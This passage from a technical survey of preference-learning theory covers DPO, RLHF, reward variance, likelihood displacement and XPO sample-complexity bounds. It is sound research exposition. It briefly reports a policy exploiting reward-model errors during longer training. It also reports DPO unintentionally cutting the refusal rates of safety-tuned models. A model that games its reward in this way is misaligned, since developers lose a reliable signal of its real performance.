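The *triangle-curl*, $\mathcal{I}(f^*)$, is the average square of this sum over three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. If the log-odds have a finite average square, the triangle-curl is zero exactly when the preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model.

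In the 73% cycle, each log-odds is 1, so the sum is 3 and its square is 9. If A, B and C are equally likely, a draw of three contains all of them 2/9 of the time. Draws with repeats contribute zero, so the triangle-curl is 9 × 2/9 = 2.

Preferences can also violate Bradley-Terry without forming a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time, the ranking is consistent. But the rewards implied by the first two comparisons would make A beat C 88% of the time. The sum around the triangle is 1, and the triangle-curl is about 0.22.

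Wills and colleagues then bound DPO's *excess loss*, the gap between its loss and the lowest loss that any predictor of the raters' choices could achieve. Their analysis uses a feed-forward network for the scores, with outputs limited to between $-B$ and $B$. If the ideal score changes smoothly enough with its input (technically, if it is Lipschitz), then with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$\text{excess loss}\;\le\;\underbrace{C\,(L_0N_0)^{-4/d}}_{\text{limited network}}+\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}(f^*)}_{\text{no reward fits}}+\underbrace{8\,\mathfrak{R}_n+2M\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}}_{\text{limited data}}.$$

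Here $L_0$ and $N_0$ control the network's depth and width, $d$ is the number of inputs, and $M=\log(1+e^{2B})$. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how well the family can fit random labels. It may grow with the network, so a larger network can reduce one error and increase another. More data or capacity does not change the middle term.

Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the middle error, proportional to the triangle-curl, when both the true and the predicted choice probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. The upper bound alone wouldn't prove that this error is unavoidable. In the 73% cycle, the best reward scores all three responses equally, so DPO leaves the policy at the base model, however much data it has. The excess loss is about 0.074, between the lower bound of 0.024 and the upper bound of 0.083.

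A larger network removes the first error only in the limit. If the prompt and response together are represented by 4,096 numbers, halving its term in the bound requires multiplying $L_0N_0$ by $2^{1024}$, or about $10^{308}$. The analysis also treats the policy as a normalized distribution over whole responses, not as a transformer that writes one token at a time. It is useful because it separates the errors, but the bound gives no realistic estimate of how large a language model has to be.

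The excess loss also limits how often DPO gets the direction of a preference wrong. Wills and colleagues define accuracy as how often the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the other response, compared with the base model. This accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt2$ times the square root of the excess loss. A policy can be accurate in this sense while both responses become less likely, which is a problem of training dynamics.

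RLHF can't fit cyclic preferences either if its reward model assumes Bradley-Terry, because it also predicts choices from differences between scores. AuxDPO has the same limitation because its offsets only add an extra score for each response, and the differences between these scores also sum to zero around every triangle of responses. To fit a cycle, a method has to model the preference between two responses directly, without giving each response its own score.

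Nobody yet knows how large this error is for the preference data that developers use. Wills and colleagues leave estimators of triangle-curl to future work. Many datasets have only one labeled pair per prompt, so they contain no triangles. To measure the error, researchers would need at least three responses to the same prompt, comparisons of all three pairs within a triple, and enough labels per pair to separate a real cycle from noise.

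## Do convergence results proved on tables predict how language models train?

The comparison of RLHF with DPO mostly assumed an optimizer that finds the exact best policy. Real training takes a limited number of gradient steps, so it also matters how fast the policy improves and which responses gain probability along the way.

Theorists usually study these questions on tables. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the RLHF objective is not concave, which makes it hard to prove that gradient steps will reach a good policy quickly. The objective isn't concave for a table either, but a table's updates are easier to analyze.

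### What one gradient step changes

Suppose raters prefer response $y_w$ to $y_l$. In a table, a small DPO step adds some amount $d$ to the winner's entry and subtracts $d$ from the loser's. The log-probabilities of the winner, the loser and any other response $z$ to the same prompt then change by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)=d(1-\pi_w+\pi_l),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)=-d(1+\pi_w-\pi_l),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(z)=-d(\pi_w-\pi_l),$$

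where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities before the step. The winner always gains and the loser always loses. All other responses change by the same factor, because only the normalizing term affects them.

In a network, the step moves shared parameters. If $g_y$ is the gradient of $\log\pi(y)$ with respect to those parameters, a step of size $d$ changes the log-probability of every response, including responses to other prompts, by about

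$$\Delta\log\pi(z)\approx d\,\langle g_z,\;g_w-g_l\rangle.$$

The gap between the winner and the loser grows by $d\,\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which can't be negative. But the winner's probability falls if $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$.

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove that a DPO step leaves a response unchanged if it never appears in the data. Their formula includes each response's own gradient but no products between the gradients of different responses, so it treats each response's update as separate. They then trained a language model for one step on a single comparison. The preferred response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely and unrelated responses barely changed, as their theorem predicts. But a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably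 more likely, although it was not in the data.

### Choosing pairs to speed up DPO

The sampling method that Shi, Zhou and Du tested on language models came from a tabular proof. They consider one prompt with $N$ possible responses and rewards between 0 and 1. Their error is the largest gap, over all pairs of responses, between the true difference in reward and the difference in implicit reward. Training starts from the base model, so the initial error is at most 1.

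If the learner draws both responses uniformly, each step changes the implicit reward of response $y$, up to a shift shared by all responses, by

$$\frac{4}{N}\sum_{y'}\big[P(y\succ y')-P_\theta(y\succ y')\big].$$

This is four times the average error in the policy's prediction of how often $y$ wins. The factor of four is the inverse of the logistic curve's slope at zero, which is 1/4. If the slope were 1/4 everywhere, one step would remove the whole error, but the curve is flatter for larger reward differences, so the step corrects those too little. Shi, Zhou and Du prove that the error after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$, which is called linear convergence.

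Their mixed samplers compensate for the flatter parts of the curve by drawing each pair in proportion to the reciprocal of the slope, which is $2+e^{u}+e^{-u}$ for a reward difference $u$. The constant term corresponds to pairs drawn uniformly, and the exponential terms to pairs in which one response comes from a distribution that favors high rewards and the other from one that favors low rewards. After $T$ steps, the error is at most $0.5^{2^T-1}$ if the sampler uses the true rewards, or $0.611^{2^T-1}$ if it uses implicit rewards, which a developer can compute. This convergence is quadratic, meaning that each step roughly squares the error. The bound for uniform sampling guarantees an error of one in a million after 27 steps, while the bound for implicit rewards guarantees it after 5.

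Shi, Zhou and Du also give an example with three responses in which uniform sampling cannot converge faster than linearly near the optimum, so the difference is not just due to a looser proof for uniform sampling.

The steps themselves become enormous as the number of responses, $N$, grows. A given response appears in only about two of every $N$ uniformly drawn pairs, so the proof multiplies its gradient by $2N^2$ and then applies a learning rate of $1/(\beta^2N)$, for a net factor of $2N/\beta^2$. In the paper's simulations, which had 20 responses and $\beta=3$, this factor is about 4. For the $10^{1000}$ responses in the earlier calculation and $\beta=0.1$, it is $2\times10^{1002}$. The paper's language-model experiments used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. The last two figures are not directly comparable, since one network parameter affects many responses, but they show how little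 the theorem helps in choosing a learning rate for a real model.

Training in few steps can still require a lot of data, because each step uses the exact gradient over all pairs. A second theorem allows noisy gradients for the mixed samplers, but the rescaled noise in each entry must be below 1/576. By a rough calculation, that takes several hundred thousand comparisons per possible response at every step.

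Shared parameters would also change the rates. Suppose the two responses are similar, so that $g_w$ and $g_l$ both have length 1 and their inner product is 0.9. A step then widens the gap between the responses by $0.2d$, compared with $2d$ in a table. Some errors would shrink ten times more slowly than others, and the proof's single learning rate could not suit them all.

The language-model version of the method draws responses from the current policy instead of uniformly. Shi, Zhou and Du justify this by proving that a policy's shortfall is at most the average error over pairs with one response from the optimal policy and one from the current policy. They justify mixing token scores only for greedy decoding, where the model always picks the top-scoring token, but they generated their training pairs by random sampling.

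They also didn't use the share of contrasting pairs given by the theory's formula. With their settings, the formula gives about 96% for Safe-RLHF and 61% for their second dataset, Iterative-Prompt, but they used 70% and 100%. In their own simulations, using only contrasting pairs had no stable advantage, so the theory does not clearly support the version they tested on Iterative-Prompt.

The table adds two more baselines to the earlier win rates, which compare each model with the base model on test prompts after three rounds of training.

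| Method | Closest sampler in the theory | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DPO (both responses from the base model) | Uniform | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| On-policy DPO (both from the current policy) | Uniform | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| Hybrid GSHF (one from each) | Contrasting pairs only | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Shi, Zhou and Du's method | Mixed | 80.7% | 84.4% |

The paper's highlighted gains over vanilla DPO are 7.4 percentage points on Safe-RLHF and 5.4 on Iterative-Prompt. Switching from vanilla to on-policy DPO accounts for 5.0 and 4.5 of those points, but both methods count as uniform sampling in the theory, so the convergence theorem doesn't distinguish between them. The more relevant gains are those over on-policy DPO, which are only 2.4 and 0.9 points.

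These experiments test only the heuristic of including contrasting pairs, not the theorem, because they report rewards, win rates and KL divergence rather than the error that the theorem bounds. A direct test would track implicit rewards on a fixed set of responses and check whether the error shrinks faster with the mixed sampler. Shi, Zhou and Du suggest extending the theory to linear softmax policies, where comparing a few responses whose features span the feature space could be enough to learn the policy.

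### Accurate reward models that train slowly

A second result concerns *policy gradient*, the kind of reinforcement learning commonly used in RLHF. The language model samples responses, and training raises the log-probability of those with above-average rewards. Developers usually judge a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues show that training speed also depends on *reward variance*, the variance of the reward model's scores over responses the language model produces.

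A reward model can be perfectly accurate even if its scores have almost no variance. Suppose a policy gives one of two answers equally often, and the reward model scores the better one 0.51 and the other 0.50. The ranking is correct, but the variance is only 0.000025. Each response contributes to the gradient in proportion to how far its score is from the average, so the policy barely changes.

Their main bound holds for any policy that chooses tokens through a softmax, which includes ordinary language models. With rewards between −1 and 1 and any realistic KL penalty, the training time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by $\gamma$ is at least

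$$\frac{1-e^{-\gamma/9}}{8L^2J^2}\cdot\frac{1}{V^{1/3}}.$$

Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, in the limit of very small steps. $V$ is the average reward variance at the start, $L$ is the maximum response length, and $J$ is the largest sensitivity of the token scores to the parameters. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

The proof doesn't need separate entries because parameter sharing matters only through the sensitivity $J$. This sensitivity stays constant in a table, but in a network it could grow during training and weaken the bound. Razin and colleagues acknowledge this and argue from their experiments that such growth does not make up for low variance in practice.

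The bound is useful for showing that the minimum training time rises as the variance falls, but it is too small to predict how long training will take. For responses of 200 tokens, a gain of 0.1, a variance of 0.01 and $J=1$, the minimum time is about $1.6\times10^{-7}$, which is less than a fifth of one step at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The bound scales with the inverse cube root of the variance, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises it only tenfold.

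Two further theorems apply only to tables. The first is that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one makes it rise much faster. The second is that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy. Low variance explains the slow cases. To prove the fast cases, Razin and colleagues had to follow the policy throughout training, which required a table.

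The guarantee for the fast case is also weak at the scale of a language model. It bounds training time only by a multiple of $1/\pi_0(y)$, where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of one particular good response $y$. If $y$ has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, $1/\pi_0(y)$ is about $10^{60}$. A network might train much faster than this, because raising the probability of one good response can also raise the probability of many similar ones.

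Razin and colleagues tested the conclusions on real networks, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with five other reward models, which differed in how many of their training comparisons came from the Pythia model's own outputs. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. Before comparing the rewards, they put them all on a common scale.

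The perfectly accurate model with low variance had a variance of 0.11 and improved the true reward significantly more slowly than the other five models. Those five ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly, but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and 0.94 with a combined measure of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, so the exact values mean little.

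In the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models leveled off sooner and sometimes reversed, as the policy began to exploit their errors.

The researchers also tried four public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters on several policies with up to 3 billion. The best reward model differed between policies. High variance is not enough by itself. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

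These results support the tabular theorems' main conclusion. The theorems prove only that certain reward models exist, and the experiments provide examples in real networks, but neither shows how often an accurate reward model has variance low enough to cause trouble. The problem is also specific to gradient training. If developers instead draw several responses and keep the highest-scoring one, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

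### When preferred responses become less likely

In a table with one comparison per prompt, DPO makes every preferred response more likely, but in language models it often makes preferred responses less likely, even as the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this *likelihood displacement*. The rejected response's probability falls even faster, so the gap between the two responses still grows, and the lost probability goes to other responses.

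Earlier researchers had attributed the drop in the preferred response's probability to limited model capacity, long responses, interference between examples or the supervised training that comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that none of these is necessary, because the drop still occurred when they trained on a single prompt with one-token responses, including in models that had skipped the supervised training. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes".

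A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose "No", "Never" and "Yes" start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and training can change only one shared number, $h$. Raising $h$ by 1 lowers the score of "No" by 1, lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and raises the score of "Yes" by 1, because "Never" is like a stronger "No" and "Yes" is the opposite of "No". To strengthen the model's preference for "No" over "Never", training has to raise $h$.

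| | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Shared number, $h$ raised by 1 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Table, same change in the odds of "No" over "Never" | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Razin and colleagues' theory generalizes this. A language model scores each token by taking the inner product of its last hidden layer (the hidden vector) and the token's output vector. A training step that favors "No" over "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. When those two vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the remaining direction may point toward the "Yes" vector.

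For longer responses, the theory leads to a score that predicts which comparisons will cause displacement. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden vectors at each token of the winner and the loser. The CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity) is

$$\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2.$$

This has the same form as the general one-step formula's condition for the winner's probability to fall, with hidden vectors in place of full gradients. Razin and colleagues trained three models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback comparisons that differed in CHES score. For every model, the winners' log-probabilities fell more in groups with higher scores, and winners in the lowest-scoring groups became more likely. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the responses and the similarity of their final hidden vectors, did not predict displacement.

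Displacement can be harmless if the probability goes to equally good responses, and DPO often improves general benchmarks despite it. It was harmful when Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests. For more than 70% of prompts, both the winner and the loser were refusals. DPO reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop, so in this experiment the formula identified the harmful data well enough to fix the problem.

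Later work examines how the effect spreads. When Kim and colleagues took a training step on a batch of comparisons instead of a single comparison, many winners became less likely. They attribute this to interference between responses with similar meanings. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports displacement on test data as well as training data. It notes that the winners and losers in datasets such as UltraFeedback are often similar because they are different models' answers to the same prompt.

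Another line of research studies the *squeezing effect*, a side effect of pushing down an unlikely token. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that such a step raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains the most. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. A large step (of size 1) that pushes down the third changes them to about 0.88, 0.11 and 0.002. Most of the probability the first token gains comes from the second, although the training example penalized only the third.

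A softmax is enough to cause squeezing, but squeezing harms the winner only if parameters are shared. The normalizing terms for the winner and loser cancel in a table of whole responses, but in a model that writes one token at a time, they stop canceling once the two responses diverge. If each opening text had its own parameters, the squeezing would affect only responses that still match the loser past that point. With shared parameters, it can spread to the winner and to other prompts.

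Several papers find that the danger is greatest when the loser is already very unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, argues that DPO reduces the gradient for these easy comparisons, but often not enough. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that making these losers even less likely brings little benefit, and proposes weakening the gradient there. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, and proposes an optimizer that avoids sharply curved regions.

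This account is compatible with Razin and colleagues' emphasis on similar responses. The winner loses probability when $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle>\|g_w\|^2$. The left side is larger when the responses are similar. It is also larger when the loser is unlikely, because the log-probability of an unlikely token is more sensitive to changes in the scores. The right side is smaller when the winner is already likely. Supervised training on the preferred responses, a common step before DPO, makes winners more likely and may therefore make displacement easier to trigger.

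### Shared features in reinforcement learning

Coupled updates affect policy-gradient training too. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) splits the kernel between two texts into a part that depends on how similar their hidden vectors are and a part that depends on how training changes those vectors. The cosine similarity between hidden vectors from different samples averaged 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. The lowest value in either model was 0.04.

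Tomihari proves that if these similarities are never negative, then when a sampled token earns a positive reward, the first part of the update raises its score more than any other token's, whatever text comes before it. Since the model tends to sample tokens that are already likely, this reinforces them across many prompts. The effect may help explain why reinforcement learning often makes a model's responses less varied, and Tomihari's models did become more confident during training. The proof leaves out the second part of the kernel, which can depend on context, so it doesn't show that confidence always rises.

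### Why some tabular results carry over

The reward-variance bound applies to language models as well as tabular policies because both use the softmax and the policy-gradient formula it relies on. The tabular theorems built on it guarantee only that certain cases exist, so a few examples in real networks are enough to support them.

The convergence rates for DPO depend much more on the tabular setting. They require every error to shrink at a similar known rate, which is possible because the table's entries are separate. The figures 0.588 and 0.611 therefore have no counterpart in a network. The advice to include contrasting pairs is more likely to work in a network, because it comes from the shape of the logistic curve. In both a table and a network, an error in the estimated reward gap produces only a weak gradient when one response nearly always wins.

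Likelihood displacement depends on interactions between responses, which a table leaves out. One way to spot such problems is to replace the table's update with $d\,\langle g_z,g_w-g_l\rangle$ and check which conclusions still follow. With this update, a small step on one comparison still widens the gap between winner and loser, but it may not make the winner more likely.

Razin and colleagues' theory gives every opening text its own freely trainable hidden vector, much as a table would, and shares only the tokens' output vectors across texts. This simplified model was enough to identify the comparisons that caused displacement in language models with up to 8 billion parameters.

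## What has been proved for general model classes?

Bounds for tables depend on the number of responses, and bounds for linear models depend on the number of features. Theorems for general model classes allow any family of policies or reward models, including the family of all settings of a transformer's weights. Their bounds depend instead on the number of models in the family and on how hard it is to find responses worth comparing.

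### Counting models instead of responses

Suppose a team has 1,000 candidate reward models and knows that one of them is correct. Each human comparison tests all of them at once. If raters choose the better response 73% of the time and a wrong candidate predicts 50%, the chance that the wrong candidate fits $n$ labels at least as well as the correct model is at most $0.972^n$. If all the wrong candidates are this far off, about 400 comparisons are enough to reject them all with 99% probability. With a million candidates, about 640 are enough.

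The number of samples required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies and does not depend on the number of possible responses. This is where the $\log|\Pi|$ term in the XPO bound comes from.

Theorists handle an infinite family of models by grouping those that make nearly the same predictions. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) uses the *bracketing number*, which is the number of groups needed to cover the family at a given precision. For example, if the reward gap between two responses can be anything from −1 to 1, there are infinitely many reward models, but the win probability only ranges from 27% to 73%. Ten groups cover that range to within 5 percentage points. For rewards linear in $d$ features, the logarithm of the bracketing number is roughly $d$ times a logarithmic factor, so the general theory includes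 the linear case.

### Measuring how hard exploration is

A class can be hard to learn even when the log of its size is small. In the earlier example with one good response among $N$, there are $N$ possible reward functions, so the log class size is about 2,300 even when $N=10^{1000}$. But the learner must try about half the responses to find the good one. A bound for a learner that gathers its own data therefore needs a second factor besides log class size.

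**Coverability** is the factor in the main XPO theorem. Solving for the single distribution that best covers the class gives

$$C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\sum_y\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\pi(y|x)\Big].$$

If one policy gives responses A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the coverability of the pair is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. The coverability of a class of $m$ policies is at most $m$, which it reaches when no two policies can give the same response. The coverability of an unrestricted table is the number of responses.

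**The eluder dimension** of a class of reward functions is the length of the longest possible sequence of surprises, where a surprise is a response on which two functions in the class clearly disagree although they nearly agree on all the earlier responses. If three responses have rewards $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, the dimension is 2, because the first two rewards determine the third. In the example with one good response, the dimension is $N-1$.

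**The sequential extrapolation coefficient** (SEC) is a more graded measure of surprise. Each round adds the squared average error of the current policy's implicit reward on new responses, divided by the larger of $V_{\max}^2$ and that reward's total squared error on earlier responses. With $V_{\max}=1$, a policy that fits the earlier data perfectly and is then wrong by 1 on average adds 1 to the coefficient. If its earlier squared errors already totaled 4, the same mistake adds only 0.25, because the earlier data was already evidence against that policy.

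Xie and colleagues prove a more general theorem that replaces coverability with the SEC. The SEC is at most a constant times $\log T$ times coverability, and it can be much smaller. In a standard linear setting, it is about $d$, up to logarithmic factors.

### How XPO explores

Ordinary online DPO samples both responses from the current policy, so it finds unusual responses only by chance. Xie and colleagues prove that this can fail even with just two possible responses. For some base models, there is a constant probability that every policy online DPO produces in the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. With $\beta=0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds. The result requires $\beta$ below about 0.087, so it doesn't cover the common default of 0.1.

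XPO adds one term to the DPO loss. If $\tilde y_i$ is the response drawn from the base model in round $i$, the new policy minimizes

$$\text{DPO loss on all comparisons so far}\;+\;\alpha\sum_{i}\log\pi(\tilde y_i|x_i),$$

where the DPO loss is a sum over comparisons. The second term rewards a policy for making the base model's typical responses less likely.

Suppose the base model gives response A a probability of 0.99 and B a probability of 0.01, and $\beta=0.1$. Early comparisons are almost all between A and another copy of A, so they give no information about B. The DPO loss then can't distinguish the base model from a policy that gives each response a probability of 0.5, even though the second policy implies that B's reward is higher than A's by $0.1\times\log 99\approx0.46$. The extra term favors the second policy, which produces B half the time, so raters' comparisons soon show whether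 B is good.

Reinforcement learning theorists call this principle *optimism*. The learner acts on the most favorable view that fits the data, and it either gets a high reward or learns that the view was wrong. Optimistic methods usually have to estimate rewards explicitly. XPO avoids this because the best achievable score on a prompt equals the reward of any response minus the optimal policy's implicit reward for it. So if we hold the rewards of the base model's responses fixed, a policy that makes those responses less likely implies a higher best score.

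### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires realizability, Bradley-Terry preferences, and that every policy in the class satisfies $|\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))|\le V_{\max}/\beta$ for every response. $V_{\max}$ can easily become large for long responses, although Xie and colleagues describe it as measurable and controllable. With $V_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the log-probability of a 200-token response can change by at most 10, or 0.05 per token on average. If training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.2, the total change is 40, and $V_{\max}$ must be at least 4.

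Transitions must also be deterministic. Ordinary text generation satisfies this exactly, because the existing text and the token the model adds determine the new text. The prompts can be random, but the theorem no longer applies if a user or a search engine replies unpredictably during an episode.

The analysis also sets $\alpha$ using the coverability, the reward range and the log class size. Developers don't know the coverability of a language model, so they have to choose $\alpha$ by trial and error. The algorithm returns the best policy from all its rounds, and the theorem doesn't count the validation data needed to identify it.

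### Why the proof works

The proof starts from the fact that, for the optimal policy, the reward minus the implicit reward is the same for every response to a prompt. Writing $h_\pi$ for the implicit reward of $\pi$, one can split the shortfall of any policy into two parts:

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi)=\underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi(y')-\log\pi^*(y')\big]}_{\text{lowered by the bonus}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(h_\pi-r)(y)-(h_\pi-r)(y')\big]}_{\text{error in estimated reward gaps}}.$$

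The formula omits the prompt for brevity. The extra term in XPO's loss directly reduces the first part. The second part measures the implicit reward's error in estimating the gap between the policy's own responses and the base model's.

Comparisons control this error only on pairs already collected, where the average squared error after $t$ rounds is of order $\log|\Pi|/t$. A policy can fit all the old pairs and still be badly wrong about its own responses only if it produces responses that earlier policies rarely gave, and low coverability means this can't happen many times. Adding up the errors over all rounds and choosing the best $\alpha$ gives a shortfall that shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|/T}$.

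None of these steps requires a separate parameter for each response or a reward that is linear in fixed features, which is an advance over the tabular and linear theorems.

### The preliminary experiment

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, each with its own set of prompts and a large batch of comparisons. A preference model, rather than people, labeled the comparisons. The baseline was the same procedure with $\alpha=0$.

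| Benchmark | Base model | Iterative DPO | XPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, adjusted for length) | 9.1 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 9.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.5 | 72.9 | 76.0 |

XPO did better on all three, but its gains on the chat benchmarks were only 2.0 and 2.3 points, and the paper notes that win rates there can differ by 3 to 4 points between training runs with different random seeds. The experiment shows that the method is practical to run and provides weak evidence that the bonus helps. It doesn't test the theorem's rate, which would require measuring the shortfall at several dataset sizes.

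### The bound for an 8-billion-parameter model

Solving the XPO theorem for the number of comparisons, and leaving out a constant and a factor of $\log^2T$, gives

$$T\;\approx\;(V_{\max}+R_{\max})^2\,e^{4R_{\max}}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

A model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so the log class size is $128\times10^9\times\log 2\approx8.9\times10^{10}$. The table below uses a coverability of 10, a permitted error of 0.1 and $V_{\max}=R_{\max}$. The leading term is the fraction on the right of the formula.

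| What training can change | Log class size | Leading term | Full formula, reward range 1 | Full formula, reward range 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 billion parameters | $8.9\times10^{10}$ | $8.9\times10^{13}$ | $1.9\times10^{16}$ | $4.3\times10^{24}$ |
| An adapter with 4 million parameters | $4.4\times10^{7}$ | $4.4\times10^{10}$ | $9.7\times10^{12}$ | $2.2\times10^{21}$ |
| 1,000 parameters | $1.1\times10^{4}$ | $1.1\times10^{7}$ | $2.4\times10^{9}$ | $5.4\times10^{17}$ |

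For the full model, the leading term is about $10^{14}$ comparisons. With a reward range of 1 and the factor of $\log^2T$ included, the requirement is about $4\times10^{19}$ comparisons. That is more than the $2.5\times10^{19}$ that everyone alive could make in a century if each person made one per second.

These numbers are far smaller than the $10^{1002}$ from the tabular calculation but still useless as guarantees. With 60,000 comparisons, the leading term alone limits the log class size to 60, which corresponds to a model with about five 16-bit parameters.

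Counting parameters greatly overstates the complexity of fine-tuning, because most of the $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ settings produce gibberish and no training run that starts from the base model would end up near them. Many other settings are practically equivalent, since small changes in the weights hardly affect any preference probability. Some are exactly equivalent, because reordering the hidden units in a layer leaves the model's outputs unchanged. In a typical model of this size, counting these exact duplicates only once reduces the log class size of 89 billion by only about 4 million.

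Limiting how far each weight can move doesn't help enough either. If each of the 8 billion weights could take only four values close to its starting point, the log class size would still be 11 billion. A useful bound requires a much shorter description of the whole change that training makes, and compression-based bounds rely on finding such a description. A smaller class also makes realizability harder to satisfy.

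### Learning from a fixed dataset

XPO collects its own comparisons, but Zhan and colleagues prove a counterpart to its guarantee for an existing dataset. Their algorithm finds the reward model that best fits the comparisons and keeps it, along with every other model in the class that fits them almost as well. It then returns the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a reference distribution of responses, taking the worst case over the reward models it kept. It uses a reference because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards.

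This extends the pessimistic rule of Zhu and colleagues from linear rewards to general ones. The shortfall relative to a target policy is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,C_r^2\,\kappa^2\,\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\mathcal{N}$ is the bracketing number at precision $1/n$, and $\kappa$ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. Each reward model in the class has an error in the average reward gap between the target policy and the reference, and a typical error on the pairs in the dataset. The coefficient $C_r$ is the largest ratio of the first error to the second across the class. The data therefore have to cover the target policy only in ways that affect the rewards that some model in the class assigns.

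When the reference is the distribution that produced the responses in the data, the returned policy is at least as good as that distribution if the true reward is among the models the algorithm kept. This holds however small the dataset is. The algorithm could always return the reference itself, which has an advantage of exactly zero under every reward model, so the policy it returns must have a worst-case advantage of at least zero.

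The theorem assumes realizability and bounded rewards. The algorithm's final step is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the strict limit on reward models with a penalty, which makes the method feasible, but the resulting algorithm differs from the one the theorem covers.

### Removing the exponential factor

The XPO bound has an exponential factor because the logistic curve is flat at large reward gaps, but part of the exponent comes from a loose inequality. Xie and colleagues bound the slope over a range twice as wide as that of the true reward gaps. Widening the range by only 1, instead of doubling it, gives a factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$ in the number of comparisons rather than $e^{4R_{\max}}$, with a different constant. Zhan and colleagues' $\kappa^2$ also grows at this lower rate.

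In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the rest of the problem to which response the others are compared against. Suppose the base model's response has a reward of 0, and two better responses have rewards of 5 and 6. They beat the base model's response 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, so telling them apart takes very many comparisons. Against a response with a reward of 5, their win rates are 50% and 73%. XPO always draws one response from the base model, so its comparisons become less informative as the policy improves.

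Their algorithm, SE-POPO, works in about $R_{\max}$ stages. In each stage one response comes from the current policy and the other from a fixed opponent, and the policy from each stage becomes the opponent for the next. The exploration bonus favors policies with a high predicted win rate against the opponent, not a high predicted reward. Even a weak opponent is good enough for the policy to improve on it by a constant amount, so after enough stages the opponent is usually close to the best response. The remaining reward gaps then lie where the logistic curve is reasonably steep. The number of comparisons is of order

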